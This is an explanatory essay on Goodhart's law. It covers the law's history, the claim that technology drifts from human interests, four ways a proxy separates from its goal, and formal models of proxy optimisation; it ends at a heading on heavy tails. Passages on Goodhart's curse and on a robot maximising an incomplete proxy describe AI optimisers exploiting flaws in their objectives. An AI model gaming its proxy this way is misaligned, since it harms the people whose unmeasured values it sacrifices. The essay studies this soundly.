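# Goodhart's law and the claim that technological progress diverges from human interests

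## What Goodhart's law says and what is claimed about progress

Goodhart's law is the generalisation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to schools, hospitals, police forces, academic publishing and the training of AI systems. Some writers apply the same reasoning to technology as a whole. They argue that firms and governments direct invention by narrow measures such as sales, crop yield or military strength, so progress moves away from what people value and creates problems that must be dealt with later.

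Most of the vocabulary can be explained with the example of a school. Parents and teachers want children to read well, reason and know something about the world. This is the *goal*, meaning what the people concerned value, whether or not anyone can measure it. Schools can't measure it directly, so they set tests and use the score as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. When little depends on the score, it is quite informative, because the easiest way to do well is to have learnt the subject. If the education ministry tied teachers' pay to the score, it would raise the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard a process searches for, selects or rewards high values of the proxy. Teachers would drill the question formats and stop teaching whatever the test leaves out. At some point, *proxy failure* would occur, meaning that further gains in the score would stop helping the children's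 education or start to harm it.

The term comes from John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, who also use the example of test scores. They note that the failure is often only partial. For example, a teacher who teaches to the test is still teaching.

### Where the law came from

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but had no direct way to do it, so many began managing the quantity of money instead. Money can be counted in several ways (cash alone, or cash plus various kinds of bank deposit), and each country tended to pick the measure, or "monetary aggregate", that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income before adjusting for inflation, and hence with inflation itself. Britain introduced a new system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary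 Management*, described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a piece carried by a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdown looked worst in the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said that the central banks had not left the targets; the targets had left them. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed the statistics anyway.

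At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated his law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and says he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. In an interview that Radix UK's *Big data* reports, he remarks that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* quotes him as writing "will start to collapse" instead, a slightly stronger claim, since "tend to" leaves room for regularities that survive.

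In retrospect, Goodhart explained the law by incentives. People who face a target adjust their behaviour to meet it. This is the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people respond to the policy. Goodhart adds that the authority that set the target also gains from a good result, because it wants to announce a success, and so it may change its own conduct or ignore manipulation it notices. Decades later, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) modelled people who alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, because an algorithm will judge them by it.

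The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, arguably before Goodhart, since versions of his law go back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

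One of Campbell's examples closely resembles the school above. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests were good indicators under normal teaching, but that payment by score corrupted them. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though his comparison of two sets of figures from Chicago is stronger evidence. The city's elections had elaborate safeguards and its census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought this was because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for much. He did not think the problem was hopeless. An outside evaluator had caught the Texarkana contractors,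 and Campbell wanted social scientists to study such safeguards and build them into institutions.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the spread of audit in British universities. She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both dropped Goodhart's "tend to", which hinted that there might be exceptions.

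The difference between these formulations matters a good deal for any argument about progress. Strathern's sentence is about the measure. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less you can learn from it about any particular student, even if students learn as much as before. Hood and Piotrowska found something comparable in British public spending, where officials had reason to classify as much as they could under protected headings. The reported figures could diverge from the true ones without any change in actual spending. Hood and Piotrowska also mention an old Soviet cartoon of a factory that meets its quota in tons by making one gigantic nail. In that case, by contrast, the measure is accurate, because the nail does weigh that much, but the supply of usable nails suffers.

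So a measure can be spoiled without damage to the goal, and vice versa. The second half of Campbell's statement covers damage to the goal, but Strathern's sentence, taken literally, does not. Later writers have distinguished at least four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from a goal, and not all of them involve cheating.

### The claim about progress

People who say that technology is going wrong by Goodhart's law mean that pursuing a measure damages the goal it stands for. The main recent statement of this view is *Development in Progress*, a long July 2024 essay from The Consilience Project, which publishes work on threats to civilisation. Its central claim is that whatever people leave out of their definition and measurement of progress "is often harmed in its pursuit".

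The argument is roughly that modern societies judge progress by a few metrics, chiefly economic and military growth. Much of what people care about most, such as meaning, intimacy or health in the full sense, is hard to measure, so institutions improve what they can count, such as GDP for a society, body mass index for a body or standardised test scores for a mind. Firms and states also compete, and a firm that spends money on preventing side effects loses ground to one that lets them fall on other people. Economists call such effects *externalities*, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision and that the price does not reflect. Many are also *deferred costs*, harms that appear, or that people recognise, well after the benefit. The essay's main historical examples are leaded petrol and artificial fertiliser. The final claim is that side effects grow as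 technology becomes more powerful and, on the present course, will eventually end civilisation.

The Consilience Project calls this sort of progress "immature". It doesn't oppose technology, and says few people would give up anaesthetics or want smallpox back. It proposes counting a change as progress only if the people making it identify its externalities and take responsibility for them as far as they reasonably can. It also counts harm to other species, and complains that the usual story of progress covers only humans. Some of its argument would therefore hold even if technology served human interests perfectly well.

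The worry that technological progress diverges from human interests predates talk of proxies. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technology was outgrowing the planet. The Canadian writer Ronald Wright used the phrase "progress trap" for an improvement that works on a small scale but is ruinous on a large one. The historian Edward Tenner wrote of "revenge effects", in which a technical fix brings trouble back in a new form.

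Quillette's *The Innovation Trap*, from March 2026, makes a more recent, related argument that starts more from rivalry than from measurement. It describes four recurring traits of technology: competition keeps invention ahead of regulation; inventions spread, including to people who mean harm; every powerful technology can do good or ill; and nobody can effectively recall a technology after its release. The essay presents these as conjectures that have survived scrutiny and says explicitly that they are not deterministic laws.

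### Three versions of the claim

It is easy to slide between quite different assertions here, sometimes within a paragraph. At least three need separate names.

- The *weak claim*: technologies often have harmful side effects that their makers did not aim at.
- The *tendency claim*: under present incentives, technological progress drifts away from human interests on the whole.
- The *inherence claim*: the drift belongs to technological progress as such, so no change of incentives or institutions would remove it.

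Case histories are enough to establish the weak claim, and hardly anyone disputes it. Someone who thinks technology has been enormously beneficial can still accept it, because it doesn't depend on how the harm compares with the good.

The tendency claim does make that comparison, and no number of case histories can settle it. A list of harmful inventions reveals little about inventions in general, because they were chosen for the harm they did. Evidence about technology as a whole would bear on the claim. This means long records of health, poverty and violence, some estimate of the delayed harms that don't yet appear in those records, and evidence on the *direction of innovation*, which is the choice of technologies that research effort goes into, as distinct from the amount of research.

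"Drifts away" is also ambiguous. It could mean that progress is making people worse off than they used to be, or that it serves them less and less well compared with what the same effort might have achieved. A country's people could live longer every decade while its laboratories neglected the diseases that mattered most to them. Rising life expectancy would therefore be strong evidence against the tendency claim in the first sense, but hardly any evidence against it in the second.

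Even a thoroughly bad record would not establish the inherence claim, because the record comes from particular institutions and the claim covers all possible ones. The claim needs a reason why any society that develops technology, under whatever rules, must end up optimizing a proxy hard enough to do damage. Evidence can count against it more easily. If governments have redirected a technology by law, tax or treaty, and the correction has lasted without shifting an equal harm elsewhere, then that part of the divergence was not inherent. A defender can reply that such corrections worked only because the technology was weak or slow enough to allow them, and that its growing power could make later ones fail.

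The Consilience Project mostly asserts the tendency claim. It blames "our current approach", says that collapse is not inevitable, and spends many pages on remedies, from stricter regulation to a design review for harms outside a product's purpose. None of that would make sense if the drift were inherent. It also writes that unwanted consequences are "a pattern common to all technology". This is the weak claim with "always" in place of "often", rather than a claim that the drift is inherent, since every invention could have some bad effect while invention as a whole left people far better off.

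Quillette's essay is harder to classify. In its account, the four traits persist because human incentives persist, and if nobody can recall a released technology, institutions can do much less. Despite its disclaimer, the essay leans towards the inherence claim.

### Nobody chose the target

In the cases that gave rise to Goodhart's law, a central bank, school authority or planning ministry picks a target. Nobody picks one for technology as a whole. A chemical company wants sales, a farmer wants yield, and an air force wants a faster aircraft than its rival's. The law therefore doesn't establish that technological progress diverges from human interests without a further step in the argument.

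One way to fill this gap is to say that societies target economic growth. Governments certainly watch GDP, but it seems doubtful that GDP directly steers much invention, since engineers don't consult it when choosing between designs.

Selection is a more promising candidate. John and colleagues argue that proxy failure can arise wherever "incentivization or selection" relies on an imperfect proxy, and selection doesn't require anyone to choose. The peacock tails in their title are an example, since no planner set them as a target. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody chose sales or military strength as the purpose of technology. Companies keep making products that sell, militaries copy weapons that win, and the rest disappear. The Consilience Project similarly argues that technology confers power, power wins contests in markets and war, and the winners' methods spread whether or not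 the victory benefits the people affected.

Selection by sales supplies a proxy and a source of pressure without anyone choosing a target, but that doesn't yet show that technology drifts away from human interests. John and colleagues describe a failure that is often partial, and *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, refers to formal work that separates the cases where optimising a proxy helps the goal from the cases where it harms it. Sales are a better proxy than tons of nails, because buyers are among the people whose goals are at stake and can refuse a nail too big to use. Bystanders who breathe the factory's smoke have no such choice, and neither do people not yet born. Courts, voters, regulators and insurers also help decide which technologies last, and they can change their minds once a harm comes to light. The Consilience Project thinks these checks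 are too slow and too easily bought. If it is right, selection could have the same effect as a chosen target in Goodhart's law. But if the checks mostly catch up, the same selection would produce a long series of harms and repairs, with no general drift.

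## Four ways a proxy separates from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone to game the measure. The four also differ considerably in how much harm they can do.

In the basic set-up, a *regulator* (whoever uses the proxy to make decisions) can't observe the goal, G, so it accepts only options that score above some threshold on a proxy, M. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure.

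### Regressional

Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error. An option with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large error in its favour. Anyone who selects on M therefore selects partly for error, and the chosen option's G will tend to be lower than its M.

The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the variation in M comes from error. If G and the error are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then for an option whose M is m points above average,

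expected lead on G = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's lead on the proxy is luck.

In a hypothetical city with 100 schools, true quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the luck of a particular year adds an error with the same standard deviation to each school's test score. Scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 points (the square root of 10² + 10²), and the top school will typically score about 35 points above average. Its quality is only about 18 points above average, so its score should fall to roughly that level if the city tests again next year. If the city could choose from 10,000 such schools, the top school would typically score about 54 points above average, but its quality would be only about 27 points above average.

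Harder selection widens the gap between score and quality from about 18 points to 27, but it also finds a better school. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, makes the same observation that when proxy and goal are positively correlated normal variables, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant think every inexact measure is subject to the regressional effect. In this simple model, though, the effect causes disappointment and no harm. Someone who argues that technological progress hurts people has to rely on one of the other mechanisms, or on an error with a different distribution.

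The schools are invented, and Manheim and Garrabrant give no recorded case from an institution either. This may be because nobody does anything that would be recorded. The closest example is what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. If an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids an honest estimate that is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low, the winner probably guessed too high.

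The *optimizer's curse* extends the point to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described it in 2006. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option will on average be too high. Picking the highest estimate also tends to favour the options that the chooser knows least about. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten, usually believing it is worth roughly $100.

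Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a prior expectation of what such actions are worth, and to distrust a high estimate more when it is noisier. This works if the prior and the assumed noise are about right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, coined "Goodhart's curse" for what happens when they are wrong and the search is very wide. He had advanced AI systems in mind. A powerful optimiser of a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates the goal, including any flaws in the correction. According to the entry, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse.

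### Extremal

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. It can happen even when nobody cheats and the measurement is exact. Suppose the goal G depends on the proxy M as G = M − M²/100, and M has so far stayed between 0 and 10. In that range the two are nearly equal (at M = 10, G is 9), so an observer would reasonably conclude that more M means more G. That is true until M reaches 50, where G peaks at 25, but any further increase in M reduces G. At M = 100, G is back to zero, where it started, and beyond that it is negative.

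Here the observer fitted too simple a model to too narrow a range of data. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the underlying process changes beyond some boundary. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of wind within that layer would be wrong for a building that rose above it.

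John and colleagues relay a possible extremal case from a large bank. The bank rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction, and soon it was paying bonuses at some of its least profitable branches. Across ordinary branches, satisfaction and profit probably rise together, since customers leave a branch that treats them badly. But the most satisfied customers may be those a branch serves at a loss. If managers gave away services to earn the bonus, the case is also partly adversarial.

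This mechanism is more serious than regression for the argument about progress, because it would allow a technology to serve people well for decades and then begin to hurt them without any change in anyone's motives.

### Causal

A proxy can also track a goal without causing it. If the regulator acts on the proxy, or on something that feeds into it, the correlation may disappear. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, but this doesn't improve the pupils' learning.

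In a less obvious case, a shared cause X feeds both the proxy M and the goal G, so that M = X + e₁ and G = X + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. M helps predict G while X varies from case to case. Once the regulator has pushed X to its maximum everywhere, only the errors still vary, and M no longer helps predict G. Pushing X up raises G, but selecting further on M does not. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to a regulator who understands the system perfectly. For example, a company with an accurate map of wind speeds may get less power than it expected from its hundredth windmill because the other ninety-nine have slowed the wind.

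Animal welfare science offers a plausible real case, which Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe in a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues. Researchers wanted to know how well farm animals were living, so they measured markers of stress, such as levels of glucocorticoid hormones in blood or faeces. These were easy to measure and let researchers avoid discussing animals' feelings, which many considered unscientific. Many studies then compared housing conditions by their effect on the hormones and made recommendations based on the results. But pleasant excitement can raise the same hormones, and an animal with low levels may simply have a dull life. Browning and Veit think the focus on stress is partly why the field overlooked positive experiences for so long. The measure separated from the goal without any gaming by the animals, because people changed the conditions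 that affected hormone levels, and these only partly matched the conditions that made the animals' lives better.

### Adversarial

In the adversarial case, people with goals of their own break the link between the proxy and the goal. When a regulator pays for the proxy M, everyone who can supply it starts to want M as well as whatever they wanted before, and looks for the easiest way to produce it. Suppose an hour's work will either catch one rat in a sewer or raise six in a cage. A bounty on dead rats will then lead people to switch from catching rats to raising them, and the official count will rise sixfold.

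Even without payment, an agent who knows what the regulator will select on can arrange for the high-scoring options to be ones that suit the agent. For instance, a contractor who knows how a ministry scores bids can propose projects that score well and also use the contractor's own equipment. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the version closest to Campbell's law.

The usual illustration is the "cobra effect". British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and India ended up with more cobras than before. The evidence for this story is weak. Manheim and Garrabrant use its name but call it only a "supposed situation", and John and colleagues cite a German book on economic policy from 2001, more than half a century after British rule ended.

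The story of Hanoi's rat bounty is better sourced, since it comes from a 2003 article by the historian Michael Vann in a journal of French colonial history. As John and colleagues retell it, French officials feared bubonic plague and in the spring of 1902 began paying rat catchers for each corpse. Deliveries rose steeply, but the number of rats underground seemed unaffected. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying one cent per tail and opened the scheme to everyone. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Then people noticed live rats without tails, which catchers had perhaps released to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the city cancelled the bounty, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

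Similar things have happened at private firms. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. Under pressure to sell more products, staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

### One case, several readings

The Hanoi bounty resembles several other kinds of trouble, and it is worth separating them because the remedies differ.

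The rat bounty would be an example of the optimizer's curse if the officials had made rough forecasts for a dozen plague measures and chosen the bounty because its forecast was the best. They should then have expected it to fall short of its forecast even if nobody had bred rats for the money, and they could have corrected for this by discounting the forecast. But people did breed rats, and discounting the forecast would not have stopped them.

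The Lucas critique fits better. Before the bounty, a dead rat meant one rat fewer. That relationship stopped holding once somebody paid for dead rats, as Lucas would have predicted. In Hanoi the critique and the adversarial mechanism describe the same events, but the critique is broader because it applies to any change of policy and doesn't require a proxy. For example, if a government promises to rescue failing banks, their past lending becomes a poor guide to how carefully they will lend in future, even though nobody has made careful lending a target.

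The breeders also created an externality when they released their rats, which became a problem for neighbours who had no part in the scheme. But an externality can occur without a proxy or a target. A factory that makes exactly what its customers want can still pollute the air for everyone else from its first day. A fine for releasing rats might have prevented the surge at the end, but it would have done little about the farms while the bounty lasted.

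John and colleagues deliberately blur this boundary by counting an externality as a proxy failure of the whole economy, because prices and profits then leave out part of what people gain or lose. This is fair if society relies on profit as a proxy for welfare. But in their reply to the commentators, they distinguish two kinds of failure. A failure is *open* if the proxy was poor to begin with, for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, and *closed* if pursuing the proxy makes it worse. Relying more on the proxy may still help when the failure is open, but it tends to make a closed failure worse.

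Many externalities look open in this sense. The price never included the harm from the factory's smoke, and that harm need not grow relative to the factory's benefit as the owner tries harder to make money. A list of technologies with bad side effects is therefore evidence of Goodhart's law only if the harm grows relative to the benefit as firms pursue sales more intensely, or if firms make their money by finding costs to push onto others.

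The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, another commentator, doubts that the proxy was to blame in Hanoi. In his reading of Vann, French sewers in a tropical climate were an ideal home for rats, so paying people to bring out dead ones was bound to fail, and the residents were coping with an impossible demand. John and colleagues answer that some goals should be abandoned, including recreating France in Vietnam, but that an unattainable goal can still be worth approaching with better proxies. Both views could be partly right. Perhaps no bounty could have emptied those sewers, but the count of tails still became a worse guide to the number of rats once people began farming rats.

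The residents wanted an income and got one, so whether the proxy failed depends on whose goal counts. John and colleagues accept that any claim of proxy failure requires first choosing a regulator, an agent and a goal, and that a failure for one party is often a success for another.

### Why it is a risk and not a certainty

John and colleagues argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever two conditions hold. People, firms or animals must gain or lose according to the proxy, and the system must be complex enough to offer several ways of raising it, some of which serve the goal less well than others. In the school example, paying for scores encourages useful teaching as well as drilling, but it may crowd out free reading, which helps the children without changing their scores. Activities that raise only the proxy often seem to take fewer resources, so even a blind search will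 eventually find them. John and colleagues also hypothesise that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure, but they say this still needs rigorous testing.

They also doubt that anyone can do without proxies, which is why they call the risk inherent. Regulators often can't see the goal directly, can't predict every consequence of what they reward, and must rank their options somehow in order to choose. Still, the proxy drifts from the goal only if nothing corrects it.

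Several things can help keep a proxy useful. Some proxies are hard to fake because they depend closely on the goal. Others inflate without becoming useless, as when everyone's grades rise but the best students still get the best ones. Regulators can lower the stakes, and economic models of incentives repeatedly show that the more easily people can distort a measure, the weaker its reward should be. This helps to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. It also helps if the people being measured care about the goal. Regulators can revise their measures, too. The pharmaceutical industry found ways around drug regulation throughout the twentieth century, but regulators kept responding, and medicines are far safer now than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

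In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education* (2023), Oliver Braganza, who co-wrote the article, recommends combining proxies that capture different aspects of the goal and adding another when something unforeseen starts to suffer. The drawback is that all this measuring takes resources. Braganza's father worked in a hospital and saw its staffing shift from medicine towards administration.

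Competition between organisations is the restraint most relevant to technology. Suppose a firm's managers seek profit by setting the sales department a revenue target, and the department sets its staff a target for telephone calls. Staff can meet their target by keeping calls short, which loses sales. If profit falls far enough, the managers must fix the targets or risk bankruptcy. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which selection at the top limits proxy failure at every level below. They suspect that planned economies suffered more from proxy failure because they lacked this check.

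By the same argument, competition keeps the firm's internal targets in line with profit but does not keep profit in line with what people value. It can even keep a bad proxy in place. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up.

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) simulates people competing on a proxy. Low scorers risk losing their place, and newcomers copy the winners' practices with small changes. An angle represents how well the proxy matches the goal. A unit of work aimed purely at the proxy contributes the cosine of that angle to the goal, so it yields half a unit at 60 degrees, nothing at 90 degrees, and half a unit of harm at 120 degrees. The population settles at a level of corruption that depends on the quality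 of the proxy and on how much people care about doing the job well, so the outcome isn't fixed, despite the word "inevitable" in the title. Fiercer competition increases the pressure towards corruption, while effort is greatest when competition is moderate. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, but these seem reasonable for a profession or an industry.

Competition therefore limits how far the proxies inside an organisation can diverge from its goals, but it also pushes organisations to pursue more of whatever proxy they compete on, such as sales or military strength. Only outside checks, such as courts and regulators, can restrain that pursuit.

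### Rules of thumb that keep working

In *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment* (2024), another commentary on John and colleagues, the psychologist Bruce Burns objected that heuristics are proxies in complex systems, yet they don't get worse through use as Hanoi's tail count did, though they sometimes give wrong answers. Heuristics are rules of thumb that replace a hard question with an easy one, and people use them constantly. For example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and doctors can sort heart-attack patients with at most three yes-or-no questions, about age, blood pressure and a racing heart.

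Burns's explanation is that the parties want the same thing. A hospital that gives its doctors the three questions wants patients to live, and so do the doctors. If the people of Hanoi had wanted to get rid of the rats as much as the officials did, tails might have been a reasonable measure. On this view, many proxies fail less because of the proxy itself than because one party is trying to impose its goal on another, so the solution may be to bring the goals closer together instead of looking for a better measure.

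John and colleagues preferred not to count such rules as proxies, because their account concerns a single number that can go up or down, and a wider definition would make it less precise. They also agreed with much of the objection. They said that shared goals protect a proxy and that regulators should build on them where they exist, but that some jobs get done only for an outside reward.

The point about numbers seems the weaker of the two. If a hospital's income depended on how many patients its doctors classed as high-risk, the answers to three yes-or-no questions would probably become unreliable quite quickly. The heuristic is protected because nobody gains by distorting the answers, so the first of John and colleagues' conditions is not met. Burns's examples therefore fit their account rather than refute it.

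The proposed solution, bringing goals closer together, would help with the adversarial mechanism, but not with the lucky school or the hundredth windmill, which involve no conflict between parties. It also wouldn't help when selection causes proxy failure, as with the peacock's tail, because that process doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

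## When more optimisation does harm: the mathematics

The four mechanisms explain how a proxy can diverge from a goal, but not whether optimising the proxy then does damage, or how much optimisation pressure that takes. Researchers have studied both questions in two simple models. In one, the proxy omits some of what people value, and everything they value competes for the same limited resources. In the other, the proxy equals the goal plus an error.

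### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world is a list of features, and the person wants more of every one. Each feature has a minimum level. Higher levels of any feature use more resources, and the total available is fixed. The person can describe only some of the features to the robot, so the robot maximises a proxy that rises with those features and ignores the rest.

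Their first theorem is that if this process settles in some state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it can't have been at its maximum. This holds however much people care about the omitted feature.

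Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of these four features, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so they make up the proxy. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a value of 16, and that no feature can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards the proxy, value rises to 20, with all four features at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that value eventually fell whichever two features they put in the proxy.

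The philosopher Sven Neth gives an even smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. The value of a state is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of either uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. Since beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is x alone, and maximising it gives x of about 4.25 and y = 0.

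If the world starts at (3, 3), one route to that maximum is as follows.

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step doesn't reduce beauty, because the starting state leaves part of the budget unused. After that, giving up one unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, then 0.17, then 0.08. The value rises a little and then falls well below its starting point, a pattern that researchers have also measured in AI training.

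If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the robot ends in the same place, but the value rises from 4 to 4.25. The person is better off, even though the proxy and the budget are the same as before and beauty ends at the same level. So the first theorem alone doesn't show that optimising a proxy does harm.

### When the trade turns bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell fill this gap with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every level of value, the set of states that are within the budget and worth at least that much, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you must eventually either exceed the budget or fall below that level of value. Diminishing returns can produce this, most simply when the value gained from each extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows.

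Their second theorem is that Compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss of value, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. In Neth's example, suppose beauty could fall to −10 (perhaps as ugliness). The robot would then give up ten more units of beauty to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the value would end at about −5.7, worse than either starting point.

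Neth thinks Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't imply any loss in the actual world. With the floor at zero, Compactness holds for both starting points, but only the person who starts at (3, 3) loses. The theorem is about what would happen if the floor were low, and the real floor may not be low.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. Suppose nothing could be worth less than zero. Every feasible state would then be worth at least zero, and Compactness would fail because these states extend downwards without end once we ignore the floors. Neth shows that this has little to do with proxies by squeezing x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1. The new scale ranks all the states in the same order and the robot does the same damage, but Compactness no longer holds.

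Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state with the highest possible value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted feature is above its floor now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present state.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that it eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because the best state contains plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. That is less than the starting value of 6 at (3, 3) but more than the starting value of 4 at the other point.

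These conditions match the two senses in which progress might "drift away" from human interests. Under Minimal Balance, people get less than the same resources could have given them, and under Actual Balance, they end up with less than they had. Neth calculates that the robot, starting from (3, 3), ends 2.4 below the best possible value and 1.75 below the starting value. The first figure is also how much value it would be worth giving up to discover and maximise the true value instead of the proxy.

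Neth's conditions also require less precision about value. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only a fact about the best ones. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the robot will drive the omitted features to their lowest possible values, the only open question is whether that would be worse than the present, and Actual Balance stipulates that it would. Neth defends it with Chesterton's fence, the principle that things are often the way they are for a reason, so one shouldn't discard them without understanding them. We can't determine from the model whether the world before a given technology was well balanced in this sense, because that is a factual question.

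The model's fixed budget is a further problem when applying it to technology. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on related mathematics, objected that the model therefore rules out improving one feature without worsening another. This is slightly too harsh, since both features can improve from (2, 2) until the budget runs out. But many inventions help people by making things cheaper, which in effect enlarges the budget. If an invention raised the limit in Neth's example from 20 to 100, maximising happiness would still drive beauty to zero, but happiness would reach 6.63, so even someone who started at (3, 3) would gain. The best possible value would also rise, to 11.3, and the shortfall from it would grow from 2.4 to 4.7. People would be better off than before, though further from the best they could have had.

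### A proxy with errors

The second model starts from the regressional set-up: the proxy M is the goal G plus an error, and more optimisation means selecting with a higher cut-off, m. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four possible results:

- *None*: M stays positively correlated with G among the selected options, and their average G rises to its maximum.
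- *Benign*: the correlation falls to zero, but the average G still rises to its maximum (or without limit, if it has no maximum).
- *Weak*: the average G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the average G falls to its minimum.

The hypothetical schools in the previous section, with their normally distributed quality and luck, are a benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend that calculation to errors that depend on the goal. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of the error and c the covariance of the two, then for a high cut-off

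average G of the selected options ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Suppose that G has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error has a standard deviation of 5, so a = 100 and b = 25, and that the cut-off is 50 points above average. If the error is unrelated to the goal, c is zero and the selected options average about 40 points on the goal. If the error tends to be higher for better options, with c = 25, the average is about 36. If it tends to be lower for better options, with c = −25, the average is about 50. In all three cases, raising the cut-off raises the average score on the goal.

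The result assumes that G varies more than the error does, which guarantees that the proxy and the goal start out positively correlated. Without that assumption, the formula can give a negative value. With a = 25, b = 100 and c = −40, each extra point on the proxy lowers the goal by a third of a point. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and anyone with some data on the goal could discover this before relying on it.

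As the cut-off rises, the correlation between M and G among the selected options falls towards zero, because almost everything above a very high cut-off is only just above it. The remaining differences in M are tiny, so they are little help in predicting G. Strathern's upper second-class degree was similarly little help in telling students apart.

### Why heavy tails are dangerous

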